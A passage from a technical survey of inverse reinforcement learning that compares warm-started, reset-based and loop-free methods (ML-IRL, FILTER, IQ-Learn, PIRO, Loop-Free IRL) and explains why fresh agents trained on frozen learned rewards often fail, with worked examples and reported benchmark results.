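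The constants matter in practice. L contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ), and the slow decay of old lag contributes another. If every round changes the reward by up to e, the lag can therefore settle as high as 2e/(1 − γ)², or 20,000e for γ = 0.99. By comparison, one update moves the soft-optimal values by at most 100e. In the worst case, a loop that takes one policy step per round needs reward updates hundreds of times smaller than a loop that solves each round fully. The theorem guarantees that some sufficiently small step size works, but it does not help in choosing one.

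The version that Zeng and colleagues tested replaces steps 1 and 2 with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a policy network and a *critic*, a network that estimates action values. Each round continues training both networks from the previous round for ten episodes, then samples five learner trajectories and makes one reward update. The step size is 0.003 for the policy and critic and 0.0001 for the reward, a ratio of 30. An episode in these tasks usually lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a round usually takes at most about 10,000 training steps.

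The tests used five simulated robots and one expert trajectory for each. The table gives scores on the true reward as percentages of the expert's score. f-IRL, an earlier method that is also interleaved, fits a state-only reward by matching the states the expert visits.

| Robot | GAIL | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state-only reward | ML-IRL, state-action reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 78 | 86 | 86 | 87 |
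| Half-Cheetah | 65 | 86 | 88 | 80 |
| Walker | 21 | 84 | 82 | 84 |
| Ant | 19 | 77 | 79 | 84 |
| Humanoid | 56 | 98 | 101 | 98 |

ML-IRL clearly beats GAIL, but its lead over f-IRL is mostly small. On Hopper, for example, the raw scores are 3,122 ± 287 for the state-action version and 3,075 ± 237 for f-IRL. Zeng and colleagues left AIRL out of this comparison because it performed poorly even after much tuning. They also didn't test a nested loop or a cold start, so the results show that a warm-started loop can imitate well from very little data, but not how much accuracy the shortcut loses. The scores are for the learner policies, so they don't test the frozen rewards.

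A second experiment did test the reward. The expert was an ordinary simulated ant, and the new environment contained an ant with two disabled legs. An agent trained there on the true reward scored 320, while one trained on the reward that state-only ML-IRL recovered from the ordinary ant scored 188. Agents trained on rewards from other methods scored 156 for f-IRL, 130 for AIRL and −1 for IQ-Learn, which derives its reward from learned action values. Running the whole ML-IRL loop in the new environment with the ordinary ant's demonstrations raised the score to 222. As in Finn and colleagues' almond-pouring experiment, continuing to update the reward worked better than reusing a finished one. The two best methods both used state-only rewards, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that choice from that of the training loop.

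### Earlier and later uses of warm starts

Warm starts were used before deep reinforcement learning, for example in Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's 2007 paper, Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning. Their method estimates a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Its sampling algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves at random across a grid of candidate rewards in which neighbours differ by a small fixed amount. For each proposed move, it evaluates the current policy under the neighbouring reward. If no action in any state beats the policy's choice, the policy is still optimal and PolicyWalk keeps it. Otherwise it runs policy iteration, an exact planning method, starting from the old policy, which usually takes only a few steps. It then accepts or rejects the move according to how probable the two rewards are, given the demonstrations.

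PolicyWalk starts each round from the previous policy to save time. This doesn't affect the rewards, because PolicyWalk finishes planning every round and would reach the same values, and the same decision to accept or reject the proposed reward, if it started from scratch. In deep methods that stop policy training early, the starting policy does affect the rewards. PolicyWalk also doesn't need an entropy bonus to keep the policy stable, since its check detects every change in the optimal action.

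The route-finding system for Google Maps that Matt Barnes and colleagues described in 2023 takes its starting values from a faster planner instead of the previous round. It learns rewards for road segments from recorded journeys, on a road network with hundreds of millions of states. A shortest-path algorithm finds the exact value of the best single route to the destination under the current rewards, and the maximum-entropy computation starts from that value. The soft value of a place combines all routes to the destination, so the best single route gives a good first estimate, and the iterations add the contribution of the others. Because the starting values are computed from the current rewards, they are never out of date. Carrying values over would also be awkward because each destination needs its own set.

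Papers on deep inverse reinforcement learning often carry the policy over without comment. In *A Novel Variational Lower Bound For Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gui and Doshi (2023) initialise the learner policy once, before the loop, and update that same policy in every round. Their reward update also uses the value estimates from policy training, so a lag in those estimates directly affects the reward.

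In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) explicitly recommend carrying the opponent's policy over from one round to the next. They study imitation in two-player games, where a learner can copy the experts' usual play and still have weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. In each round, their algorithm trains an opponent to seek out states where the learner's action probabilities differ most from the expert's. The opponent's reward is the size of this difference, so the reward changes only as the learner changes. They argue that if the learner has moved only slightly, the best opponent may also have changed little, and starting from the previous one can speed up convergence considerably. This is a practical suggestion that they did not test. Their inner problem has no entropy bonus, so the best opponent could still change abruptly. Such a change matters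 less here than in reward inference, because an opponent that finds nearly as much disagreement as the best one is almost as useful.

Freihaut and colleagues also recommend using behavioural cloning for the first policy when recordings are available. Ho and Ermon had made the same suggestion for GAIL. How well the cloned policy performs at the start depends on the data. In the experiments of Zeng and colleagues, a policy cloned from one Hopper trajectory scored 20 and a policy cloned from ten scored 378, while the experts scored more than 3,500.

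A good clone can also delay reward learning. In the two-action example, the expert picks action a 90% of the time, and a perfect clone does the same from the first round. If the reward update samples from the clone, the learner's visits already match the expert's, so the gradient is zero. The loop appears to have converged even though both actions still have a reward of zero. The reward starts to change only after policy training under these equal rewards pulls the learner back towards 50%, so that its visits no longer match the expert's.

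### Value estimates from outdated rewards

A warm start usually carries over the critic as well as the policy, and the critic's estimates are based on rewards that the loop has since changed. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the reward has been 1 per step for long enough that the critic values every state at 100. If the reward then drops to 0 and each sweep replaces every estimate with the immediate reward plus γ times the next state's estimate, the values fall to 99, then 98.01, and take 69 sweeps to halve.

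The critic first corrects its estimates for the states it sees often in its training data. This uneven correction can mislead the policy, whereas it would hardly be affected if all the estimates fell together. Suppose the estimate for a familiar state has fallen to 50 while that of a rarely visited neighbour is still 100. Moving to the neighbour then has an apparent advantage of 0 + 0.99 × 100 − 50 = 49, although there is no reward there. When rewards rise, rarely visited states seem worse than they are.

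Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) encountered this problem in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, when they adapted AIRL to learn from screen images. They used *reward normalisation*, shifting and rescaling the reward after each discriminator update to keep its mean and standard deviation fixed. In the example above, this would have removed the drop from 1 to 0. Normalisation cannot help when an update changes which states have high rewards.

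Normalising the reward can also change the learned policy. Tucker and colleagues justify normalisation on the grounds that shifting the reward or rescaling it by a positive factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which is true of tasks that never end or always last equally long. In other tasks, a shift biases the agent towards longer or shorter runs. Rescaling also changes how random a soft-optimal policy is.

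Tucker and colleagues did not test normalisation separately. The largest improvement came from training the discriminator on more of the policy's past experience, which brought the agent close to expert level in Catcher, a simple game about catching falling blocks. In the racing game Enduro, the change raised the score above zero, but it remained far below the expert's 400 or more. To collect the extra experience, they ran several policy updates for each discriminator update. This also gave the policy more time to adapt to each reward, which may account for part of the gain.

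Blondé and colleagues tested two forms of normalisation, scaling returns by running statistics and a related technique called Pop-Art, in a version of GAIL that reuses stored experience. Neither helped, and both made the results significantly worse on Hopper and Walker. They argue that a critic has to adapt quickly early in training, and that statistics gathered over a long history slow it down because they still contain old rewards. This is compatible with the finding of Tucker and colleagues, who used only the latest batch of trajectories. Blondé and colleagues had success when they stored transitions without their rewards and computed the reward with the latest network whenever the critic trained on them. This keeps old rewards out of new training targets, although the critic's own estimates still need time to adjust.

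They also found that their method failed without a limit on how steeply the learned reward could vary between similar states and actions. Sharp peaks in the reward produce sharp peaks in the critic's estimates, and the policy then overfits to them. The limit makes each reward easier to learn from, but it doesn't stop the reward from changing between rounds.

The problem is harder when the loop must learn a model of the dynamics along with the reward and the policy. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had to do this in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because they applied the two-timescale scheme to recorded data alone. In one of their two algorithms, performance could alternate between near-optimal and mediocre during training. They attributed this to a weak and noisy learning signal, and thought the changing dynamics model was a likely second cause.

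Long training can also reduce a policy network's ability to learn. A common type of network unit outputs zero and passes back no gradient whenever its input is negative. If its input becomes negative for all the training data, ordinary training may never make it active again. A policy that almost always chooses the same action can also be slow to adapt. If it chooses another action once in 1,000 visits to a state, and a reward update makes that action the best, it will collect very little evidence of the change. A new policy with four equally likely actions would try that action about 250 times in the same number of visits. Some methods therefore reset the policy from time to time.

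### Reward errors where the policy no longer goes

The reward update compares the states the expert visits with those the learner visits, so it has no data about states that neither visits. Early in training, the learner wanders widely, so the update can correct the reward in many states. A warm-started learner later stays close to the expert's route, and corrections elsewhere stop. A reward stored as a table then keeps its last values in those other states, but a neural network's outputs there can still change, because an update based on one state also affects the outputs for others.

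In the small maze, suppose a late update accidentally gives the robot 0.2 for each push against the wall in cell 5, with γ = 0.9 and the goal reward still 1. Walking there from cell 1 and pushing forever is worth about 1.46, while going straight to the goal is worth 0.81. A cold-started policy would probably find cell 5 while exploring and stay there. The expert never goes to cell 5, so the next reward update would lower the reward for pushing, and the error would soon disappear. A warm-started policy that walks straight to the goal never encounters the error. Its behaviour still matches the expert's, so the reward update doesn't correct the error, which remains in the frozen reward, where a fresh agent can find it.

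The convergence theorem for ML-IRL rules this out by assuming that the policy step uses exact action values for every state. The policy would then respond to the higher reward in cell 5 without having to go there first. Soft actor-critic has to estimate those values from experience. A soft-optimal policy gives every action some chance, but that chance can be negligible. If an action's soft value is 10 below that of the best action, the policy chooses it less than once in 22,000 visits, and the tested version of ML-IRL samples only five learner trajectories per reward update.

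Keeping older experience for the reward update helps because it includes states the current policy no longer visits. Guided cost learning does this, as do Tucker and colleagues. Blondé and colleagues train their discriminator on a store of past transitions, but the store has a fixed size and drops the oldest first. Once the store drops the learner's early visits to a state, the discriminator again has no examples from that state.

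## Shortening the policy search or removing it

A warm start saves a policy from relearning old skills, but it does not help the policy find a reward that has moved somewhere new. Some researchers therefore use the demonstrations to shorten the policy search, while others reformulate the problem to avoid a separate search. The choice affects speed and whether the method produces a policy, a reusable reward or both.

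### A reward on any leaf

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) uses a tree to show how many runs the policy search can take. Each run starts at the root, each action picks a branch, and after T steps the run ends at a leaf. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Every candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else, so the learner gets no reward until it reaches the right leaf, and each failed run rules out only one leaf.

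With two actions, the tree has 2²⁰ leaves (about a million) after 20 steps and about a billion after 30. Swamy and colleagues prove that for standard loops, the number of interactions needed to bring the policy's return within half the maximum return of the expert's can grow as |A|^T, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the number of steps. A warm start doesn't change this, because knowing the path to one leaf gives no information about the others.

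The tree is a worst case, and many real rewards give some feedback along the way. Even in the tree, most of the search is unnecessary, because the learner only has to do as well as the expert and the demonstrations show which states the expert visits.

### Expert resets

An expert reset starts a training run in a state from the demonstrations. Suppose the current reward is at the expert's leaf and the learner starts at the last fork on the expert's path, where it has only two actions to try. Once it knows the right one, it can start one fork earlier, try both actions there and then follow what it has already learned. Working back through all 20 forks this way takes about 40 trials instead of a million.

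Swamy and colleagues develop two algorithms from this idea. One trains a separate policy for each time step, starting with the last. The other trains a single policy, which is more practical when runs are long. Each of its rounds has four steps:

1. Pick a random time step, and start the learner in a state that the expert visited at that step.
2. Take one random action, then follow the current policy to the end of the run. Repeat this to collect a batch.
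3. Choose the reward under which the expert's complete runs beat the learner's by the widest margin.
4. Score the batch with this reward, estimate the value of each action in the expert's states, and update the policy using the data from all rounds so far.

To keep the error of a round below ε with probability 1 − δ, both algorithms need at most on the order of

log(|Π||F|/δ) × T³|A|²/ε²

interactions, where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards. Doubling the horizon multiplies T³ by eight, whereas it squares the number of leaves in the tree.

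The disadvantage of resets is that errors can compound. If the average training error is ε, the learner's return over a run of T steps can fall short of the expert's by as much as εT². Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, and 10% of the time the learner makes a mistake in the first state that loses it 1 point in every later step. Only one training run in 100 starts in the first state, so the average training error is 0.001. But every real run starts there, so the learner loses about 10 points per run on average, which is 0.001 × 100². If every training run started there too, the training error would be 0.1, and the loss would be at most that error times T, which is also 10 points.

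Behavioural cloning has the same quadratic worst case and needs no interaction with the environment, but a clone never observes the consequences of its actions. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three rows, in which the learner is rewarded for staying in the upper two and the expert stays in the middle one. If the policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row, a learner that has seen whole runs can move up on the first step, so that a slip still leaves it in a rewarded row. A clone copies the expert and goes straight ahead, so the same slip takes it out of the rewarded rows.

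FILTER, the practical method from Swamy and colleagues, starts each run in an expert state with probability α and in the usual place otherwise. They could prove only that the loss is at most the smaller of the two bounds, each with its own training error, because good average performance over the mixture does not ensure good performance from either kind of start. In tests on simulated walking robots and ant mazes, FILTER found strong policies faster than an improved version of GAIL on four of five tasks. An even mixture worked best for the walking robots, but in the mazes, where exploration is hardest, every run had to start in an expert state.

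FILTER's guarantee covers only the policy. Some other behaviour may score higher than the expert's under the final reward. A learner that starts on the expert's path may never find that behaviour, but a new agent exploring from the usual starting point might.

### Expert bootstrapping and pessimism

Resets require a simulator that can start in any state. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) avoids this requirement by giving the demonstrations to the critic. It makes two changes to a maximum-entropy loop.

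The first change, expert replay, fills half of each training batch with expert transitions scored by the current reward. The critic can then learn that the expert's states are valuable before the policy has reached them.

The second change concerns the critic's estimate of the next state's value. Soft actor-critic bases this estimate on an action ã chosen by the current policy, which may be a poor choice. For an expert transition, the expert's own next action a_E is also available, so Wu and Choudhury combine the two:

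V(s′) = α log[exp(Q(s′,a_E)/α) + exp(Q(s′,ã)/α)]

Here α is the weight of the entropy bonus. When α = 1, values of 5 for the expert's action and 2 for the policy's action give a result of 5.05. The critic can therefore assign a high value to a good state even if the policy doesn't yet choose good actions there.

The table gives the number of rounds needed to reach 70% of the expert's performance.

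| Robot | Original loop | Expert replay | Both changes | Speed-up with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 | 2.13× |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 | 2.6× |
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 | 18× |
| Walker | 296 | 160 | 88 | 3.36× |

Expert replay alone saves less than 5% of the rounds on Half-Cheetah, and most of the gain on Hopper comes from the second change. Learner data is still necessary. When Wu and Choudhury trained on expert transitions alone, performance was worse, probably because nothing kept value estimates low in states outside the expert data.

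The loop produces both a policy and a state-only reward. However, the policy is trained with expert transitions, so the reward never has to guide an untrained policy to the expert's states. The speed-ups are for policies trained with these transitions, and a new agent that has only the frozen reward may learn much more slowly.

Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that expert replay doesn't solve the exploration problem in the tree. The critic learns that the leftmost path is good, but the learner still has to try the other branches to find out they are worthless. Their solution comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed dataset and so can't test actions missing from it. Its algorithms are *pessimistic*, meaning they give those actions low values. This keeps the learner near the demonstrations without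 resets, which would be impractical for a real robot in the middle of a backflip. The learner's own runs are also added to the dataset, so it can still learn to recover from mistakes.

Wu and colleagues tried four offline algorithms. With one of them, conservative Q-learning, the learner needed 107 rounds to hold 90% of expert performance on Walker and 52 on Ant, compared with 597 and 113 with expert replay. On Half-Cheetah, two of the four algorithms were slower than expert replay. The clearest gain was in an ant maze, where conservative Q-learning reached 97% of expert performance, behavioural cloning 74% and expert replay 21%. Wu and colleagues caution that pessimism may be the wrong approach if the learner cannot act as the expert does and has to reach the goal another way.

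They deliberately make the action values pessimistic and leave the reward unchanged. Someone who keeps only the frozen reward therefore loses the critic and its pessimism, and a new agent trained on that reward must again explore every branch.

### IQ-Learn reads the reward off the action values

The action values of a soft-optimal policy determine V and the action probabilities. Rearranging the definition of Q gives a reward as well:

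r(s,a,s′) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′)

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use this to replace the separate reward and policy with a single network for Q. Substituting the formula into the maximum-entropy likelihood gives

E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ (Q(sₜ,aₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁))] − V(s₀)

IQ-Learn maximises this expression with an added penalty on large rewards. If Q is a table with one number per state and action, the problem is concave and has a single optimum. With a small set of actions, the policy can be computed directly from Q, so it always matches the current reward. With continuous actions, the log-sum-exp is hard to compute, so IQ-Learn trains a policy network alongside Q and alternates between updating the two.

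IQ-Learn trained on one demonstration for each of five simulated robots, and its policies reached 93% to 100% of the expert's score. On Hopper, the rewards it recovered had a 0.99 correlation with the true rewards.

The demonstrations still leave the reward ambiguous. Adding a number b(s) to every action value in state s raises V(s) by the same amount and leaves the policy unchanged. The reward changes by b(s) − γb(s′), which is potential shaping with Φ = −b. The penalty on large rewards selects one of these equivalent rewards, which need not be the true one.

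Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the dynamics, which makes them difficult to transfer. In the small maze, suppose that IQ-Learn has recovered the old action values exactly and that there is no entropy bonus, so V is the value of the best action. After the wall moves to between cells 2 and 3, pushing east in cell 2 leaves the robot where it is. The formula still gives each push a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09, because Q includes the value of arriving in cell 3. Pushing forever is worth 0.9 and the detour to the goal about 0.66, so a fresh agent keeps pushing against the wall.

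Fitting a separate reward network to transitions from the old maze would avoid this error, and Garg and colleagues suggest a similar step as future work. Swamy and colleagues consider the whole approach wasteful because the method has to use samples to learn how the dynamics affect Q and then remove that effect. The extra fitting step can also introduce errors. They also doubt that it would give consistent rewards for experts who acted under different dynamics.

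Zeng and colleagues object that methods of this kind gain speed but lose reward accuracy. They say IQ-Learn estimates the policy well in its training environment, but predicting behaviour under other dynamics also requires a good estimate of the reward. In their test on the disabled ant, the IQ-Learn reward did far worse than their own, which supports the objection for transfer.

### PIRO limits the size of each reward update

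*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) shows that IQ-Learn and ML-IRL maximise versions of the same likelihood. Its method nevertheless keeps an explicit reward, because an explicit reward is easier to separate from the dynamics. The method is meant to make the loop more stable by ensuring that no reward update makes the demonstrations less likely.

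Let L(θ) be the likelihood for reward parameters θ, and let L_old(θ) be an approximation that uses the policy from before the update. If no reward changes by more than ε, then

L(θ_new) ≥ L_old(θ_new) − Cε

Both sides are equal at the old parameters, so an update that raises the right-hand side also raises the true likelihood, as long as the loop solves the policy problem exactly in each round.

This guarantee is much less useful than it looks because the constant C is so large. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C is about a billion. No update can raise the right-hand side. The discounted visits of each policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), so changing the rewards by at most ε can raise L_old by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). But C is at least 2|A|/(1 − γ)², so the penalty always exceeds the gain. The right-hand side is therefore highest when the reward stays the same, which keeps the likelihood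 from falling but means the loop learns nothing.

PIRO, the practical algorithm, replaces C with a much smaller coefficient and adjusts it to keep each update near a chosen size. It warm-starts the policy, trains it with soft actor-critic for a few rounds, and then takes several penalised gradient steps on the reward. PIRO has no guarantee, so the evidence for its stability is experimental.

Trained on one demonstration per robot, PIRO's policies reached 93% to 108% of the expert's score on five simulated robots, compared with 87% to 101% for ML-IRL. PIRO's lead was larger in a small ant maze, where it scored 25.7, compared with 35.6 for the expert and 11.9 for the best alternative. Each round of PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds, slightly longer than a round of ML-IRL, so PIRO improves the results without shortening the policy search in each round.

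In the same experiments, IQ-Learn reached 31% to 94% of the expert's score on the five robots, and FILTER reached at most about 5%. Chen and colleagues gave all methods the same batch sizes and training steps, which may not have suited every method. FILTER's original tests also used 25 demonstrations per robot. The large differences are a reason not to rely on any single benchmark for these methods.

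PIRO returns both a policy and a reward. In one test of the reward, Chen and colleagues added wind to a lunar lander simulation. A policy trained with the original reward in these conditions generally landed well, with some failures.

### Loop-Free IRL recovers the reward in stages

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) removes the loop but still produces an explicit reward. The method starts with a *diffusion policy*, a form of behavioural cloning that generates actions by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Training adds noise to the expert's actions and teaches a network to predict that noise. The network's predictions show in which direction an action has to change to become more typical of the expert.

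This direction is the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action. If the expert is soft-optimal, log π is Q − V, up to the weight of the entropy bonus. V doesn't depend on the action, so log π and Q have the same gradient, up to that weight. Suppose the weight is 1 and a driver's steering angles in some state are normally distributed with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. At an angle of 0.3, the slope of log π is −10, so the slope of Q is also −10. Integrating the slope from 0.2 to 0.3 shows that Q is 0.5 higher at 0.2 than at 0.3. We can use the slopes to compare actions within a state, but not to tell whether the state itself is good or bad.

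After training the diffusion policy, the method runs three stages once each:

1. It trains a network for Q to match the slopes, while also requiring each expert action to score higher than slightly altered versions of it. It then fits the soft value V to this Q.
2. It estimates an offset b(s) for each state, adds it to Q, and fits V again.
3. It computes Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for recorded transitions and trains a reward network to predict the result from the state and action.

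No stage interacts with the environment, but the method needs recorded behaviour from a reference policy in addition to the demonstrations.

The offset in stage 2 is the same b(s) that IQ-Learn does not determine. Loop-Free IRL chooses it by keeping the implied rewards small and setting the value of final states to zero. This choice is a convention, since many other offsets fit the expert's behaviour equally well. Because the reward network takes only the state and action as input, a wrong offset makes the reward depend on the state that the action led to in the original environment. This is harmless there, but the shaping no longer cancels if the dynamics change.

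The table gives average running times in hours, including the time spent training the diffusion policy. The Push-T task is to push a T-shaped block into place, and the Pen task is to turn a pen with a robotic hand. DRAIL is a version of GAIL with a diffusion model as its discriminator, and CLARE learns from recorded data alone.

| Task | Loop-Free IRL | Fastest alternative | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
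| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38, AIRL | 6.88 | 9.76 |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65, DRAIL | 10.10 | 13.80 |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05, DRAIL | 10.88 | 13.33 |
| Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33, DRAIL | 13.72 | 18.42 |
| Push-T | 0.62 | 1.57, AIRL | 8.55 | 9.50 |
| Pen | 1.71 | 3.79, CLARE | 14.88 | 18.52 |

Loop-Free IRL was 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the best alternative. It stops once it has a reward, so training a policy on that reward still requires a full policy search. The diffusion policy can also act on its own, but it has the usual weaknesses of a behaviour-cloned policy.

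Chen and colleagues compared the recovered rewards with the true ones on the same states and actions. They used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman's, which compares only their rankings. Averaged over the six tasks, Loop-Free IRL had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 and a Spearman correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.66 and 0.74 for AIRL, 0.69 and 0.72 for ML-IRL, and 0.53 and 0.64 for IQ-Learn. IQ-Learn's results support the objection that it loses reward accuracy. But shaping can change these correlations without changing the optimal policy, so some of Loop-Free IRL's lead may come from its choice of offset.

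As a retraining test for the mazes and the kitchen, they also trained a soft actor-critic policy on the finished reward and scored it in the original environment. The policy reached the goal in 98% of attempts in the small maze, 39% in the medium one and 31% in the large one. Yet the Pearson correlation was about the same in the small maze (0.83) and the large one (0.84), so a high correlation doesn't guarantee that a new agent can learn the task. The lower success rates don't prove that the reward is wrong, because larger mazes are harder to explore even with a perfect reward.

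The results also depend on the margin by which stage 1 requires expert actions to outscore their altered versions. Halving this margin reduced success in the small maze from 98% to 57%, and doubling it reduced success to 61%. Performance also fell with fewer demonstrations. Each maze experiment used 2,000.

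## Training a fresh agent on the frozen reward

Inside the loop, a reward rarely has to guide an untrained policy unaided. The policy may come from the previous round, start its runs on the expert's path or train on expert transitions. The retraining test takes this help away:

1. Freeze the reward, including any statistics that normalise its output.
2. Give a new policy and critic random parameters and an empty store of experience, with no demonstrations.
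3. Train the policy on the frozen reward in the original environment.
4. Score it on the true reward, which it never receives during training.
5. Repeat with other random seeds, both for learning the reward and for training on it.

Step 5 needs separate seeds for reward learning and agent training because chance affects both. A fresh agent can fail on a good reward because it explored badly, and a method that usually produces bad rewards can occasionally produce a good one. Five agents trained on the same reward are all exposed to the same errors in it, so they provide much less evidence about the method than five agents each trained on a separately learned reward.

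### A corridor with an error at one end

Suppose a corridor has five cells. The agent starts in cell 3 and makes ten moves, each one cell left or right. A move into an end wall leaves it in place. The true reward is 1 for each move that ends in cell 5. The expert walks right, so the loop learns sensible rewards for cells 3 to 5. Neither the expert nor the learner visits cells 1 and 2, so the network's rewards for those cells are arbitrary.

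| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Learned reward | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Going right and staying in cell 5 earns 0.5 + 9 × 1 = 9.5 under the learned reward and 9 under the true reward, which is the highest possible true return. Going left and staying in cell 1 earns 0 + 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 under the learned reward and 0 under the true reward.

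An agent that starts from the carried-over policy already goes right and almost never discovers this. If it moves left 1% of the time, it reaches cell 1 in about one run in 10,000. A fresh agent that starts by choosing left and right with equal probability walks straight to cell 1 in a quarter of its runs. Once it has compared the two ends, it goes left and gets a true return of zero, even though the learner policy scores perfectly on the task.

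### More training for the learner, worse rewards for fresh agents

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this kind of failure in rewards learned from preference comparisons, not from demonstrations. In this setting, a labeller compares two short recordings of behaviour and picks the better one, and a network learns a reward that predicts the choices. If the network gives the recordings total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the model assumes that the labeller picks the first with probability

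exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A lead of 1 makes this probability 73%, and a lead of 3 makes it 95%. The rest of the loop is the same as before, and the learner supplies new recordings in every round. McKinney and colleagues used a program as the labeller. It sampled its answers from the formula above using the true reward, which they could also use to score every policy.

Their main experiment used Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Each run of reward learning used 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. They varied only the learner's total training, from 1 million to 8 million steps, or an average of 20,000 to 160,000 per round. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five fresh agents on each.

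Longer training raised the learners' true returns but lowered those of the fresh agents. Choosing a setting by the learners' performance would therefore have selected the one that produced the worst rewards.

The argument for nested loops, that more policy training between reward updates makes each update more accurate, assumes that the policy responds to the reward in every state, which may explain why this result seems to contradict it. Here the reward network only learns about behaviour that the learner produces, and a well-trained learner produces little bad behaviour. McKinney and colleagues plotted the true rewards of the recordings from example runs. With 8 million steps, the recordings were concentrated at high rewards, while with 1 million they covered the whole range much better. Their explanation is that the network overfits to good behaviour and has too few examples of the transition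 from bad to good, which a fresh agent needs first.

They present this as a hypothesis. Longer training changed the learner and the data together, and the experiment didn't vary the data alone. The fresh agents also had to search for a good policy with soft actor-critic, so some may have failed because the reward was hard to optimise.

A second experiment rules out that possibility. It uses a 20-by-20 grid split into an inside and an outside room by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying inside. The grid is small enough to compute the soft-optimal policy for the frozen reward directly, so any failure must come from the reward. With a single reward network, over 20 seeds, some of the new policies did much better than their learners, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero.

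The learners usually stayed inside, so the network had little data on the outside room and sometimes gave cells there a higher reward than any cell inside. When McKinney and colleagues instead averaged the outputs of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its learner. They trained each network on a different resampling of the comparisons and normalised its output before averaging.

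Averaging helps because the networks' rewards are similar where they have data but tend to differ elsewhere. Suppose all five give the inside room a reward of 10, but one gives an unvisited cell outside 12 and the others give it 0. The average for that cell is 2.4, so the optimal policy stays inside. Averaging would not remove an error shared by all five networks. The learners performed about equally well with one network or five, so comparing their policies would have shown no benefit from averaging.

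McKinney and colleagues caution that they tested only simple true rewards, and that the remedies that worked here, shorter learner training and ensembles, may not work on larger problems. They did not see the Half-Cheetah effect in a grid of 10 by 10 cells, where longer learner training did not noticeably harm the new policies. They suggest that in such a small environment the learner either finds the best policy for the reward in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely, and that a gradual decline is therefore unlikely.

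It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to demonstrations, but there is reason to expect the problem to be at least as bad. Preference data can include comparisons between two bad recordings, whereas demonstrations show only good behaviour. All the examples of bad behaviour therefore have to come from the learner, and they become rarer as it improves.

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) found that fresh agents trained on frozen rewards from AIRL, which does learn from demonstrations, did much worse than AIRL's own learner policies. The task was to steer a point around a wall to a goal, and scores closer to zero are better. The learner policies scored −5.4 with a state-only reward and −5.1 with a state-action reward, about the same as the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. Fresh agents trained on the frozen rewards in the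 same maze scored −27.3 and −30.7, averaged over nine seeds. The same failure appeared in the EvIL experiments with other methods that learn from demonstrations.

### Repaired rewards and longer training

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, had more success with a method that learns a correction to add to a human-written reward, rather than learning a reward from scratch. The data are again simulated preferences, this time between runs of a policy trained on the current reward and runs of a reference policy, such as a behavioural clone of a few human demonstrations.

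The training objective discourages unnecessary corrections by penalising any change to the rewards of two runs that the original reward already ranks correctly. If the original reward ranks them wrongly, the objective favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one. This helps because the errors that trap fresh agents are rewards that are too high. The penalties fade over the rounds, so the method can still correct rewards that are too low.

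Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran a retraining test with three seeds in simulations of motorway traffic, pandemic restrictions and glucose monitoring, where the agent doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes. New policies reached near-optimal true returns in all three tasks. When the policies were trained for longer than in the repair loop, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In glucose monitoring, it eventually deteriorated after much longer training.

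A likely reason is that the repair loop never encountered the behaviour that appears late in training. The algorithm assumes that each round finds the optimal policy for the current reward, but each round trains for a limited number of steps. If an exploit takes more steps than that to find, no preference counts against it. In the corridor, a fresh agent would pass the retraining test if it happened to find cell 5 early and training stopped there, although longer training would lead it to cell 1.

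Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend retraining for the same number of steps as the repair loop used. This avoids the problem without correcting the reward, and it gives up one reason for keeping a reward, which is to train a better agent later with more computation or a stronger algorithm. A pass is therefore more convincing if the true score stays high when training continues well past the original number of steps.

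### Wrong rewards and failed searches

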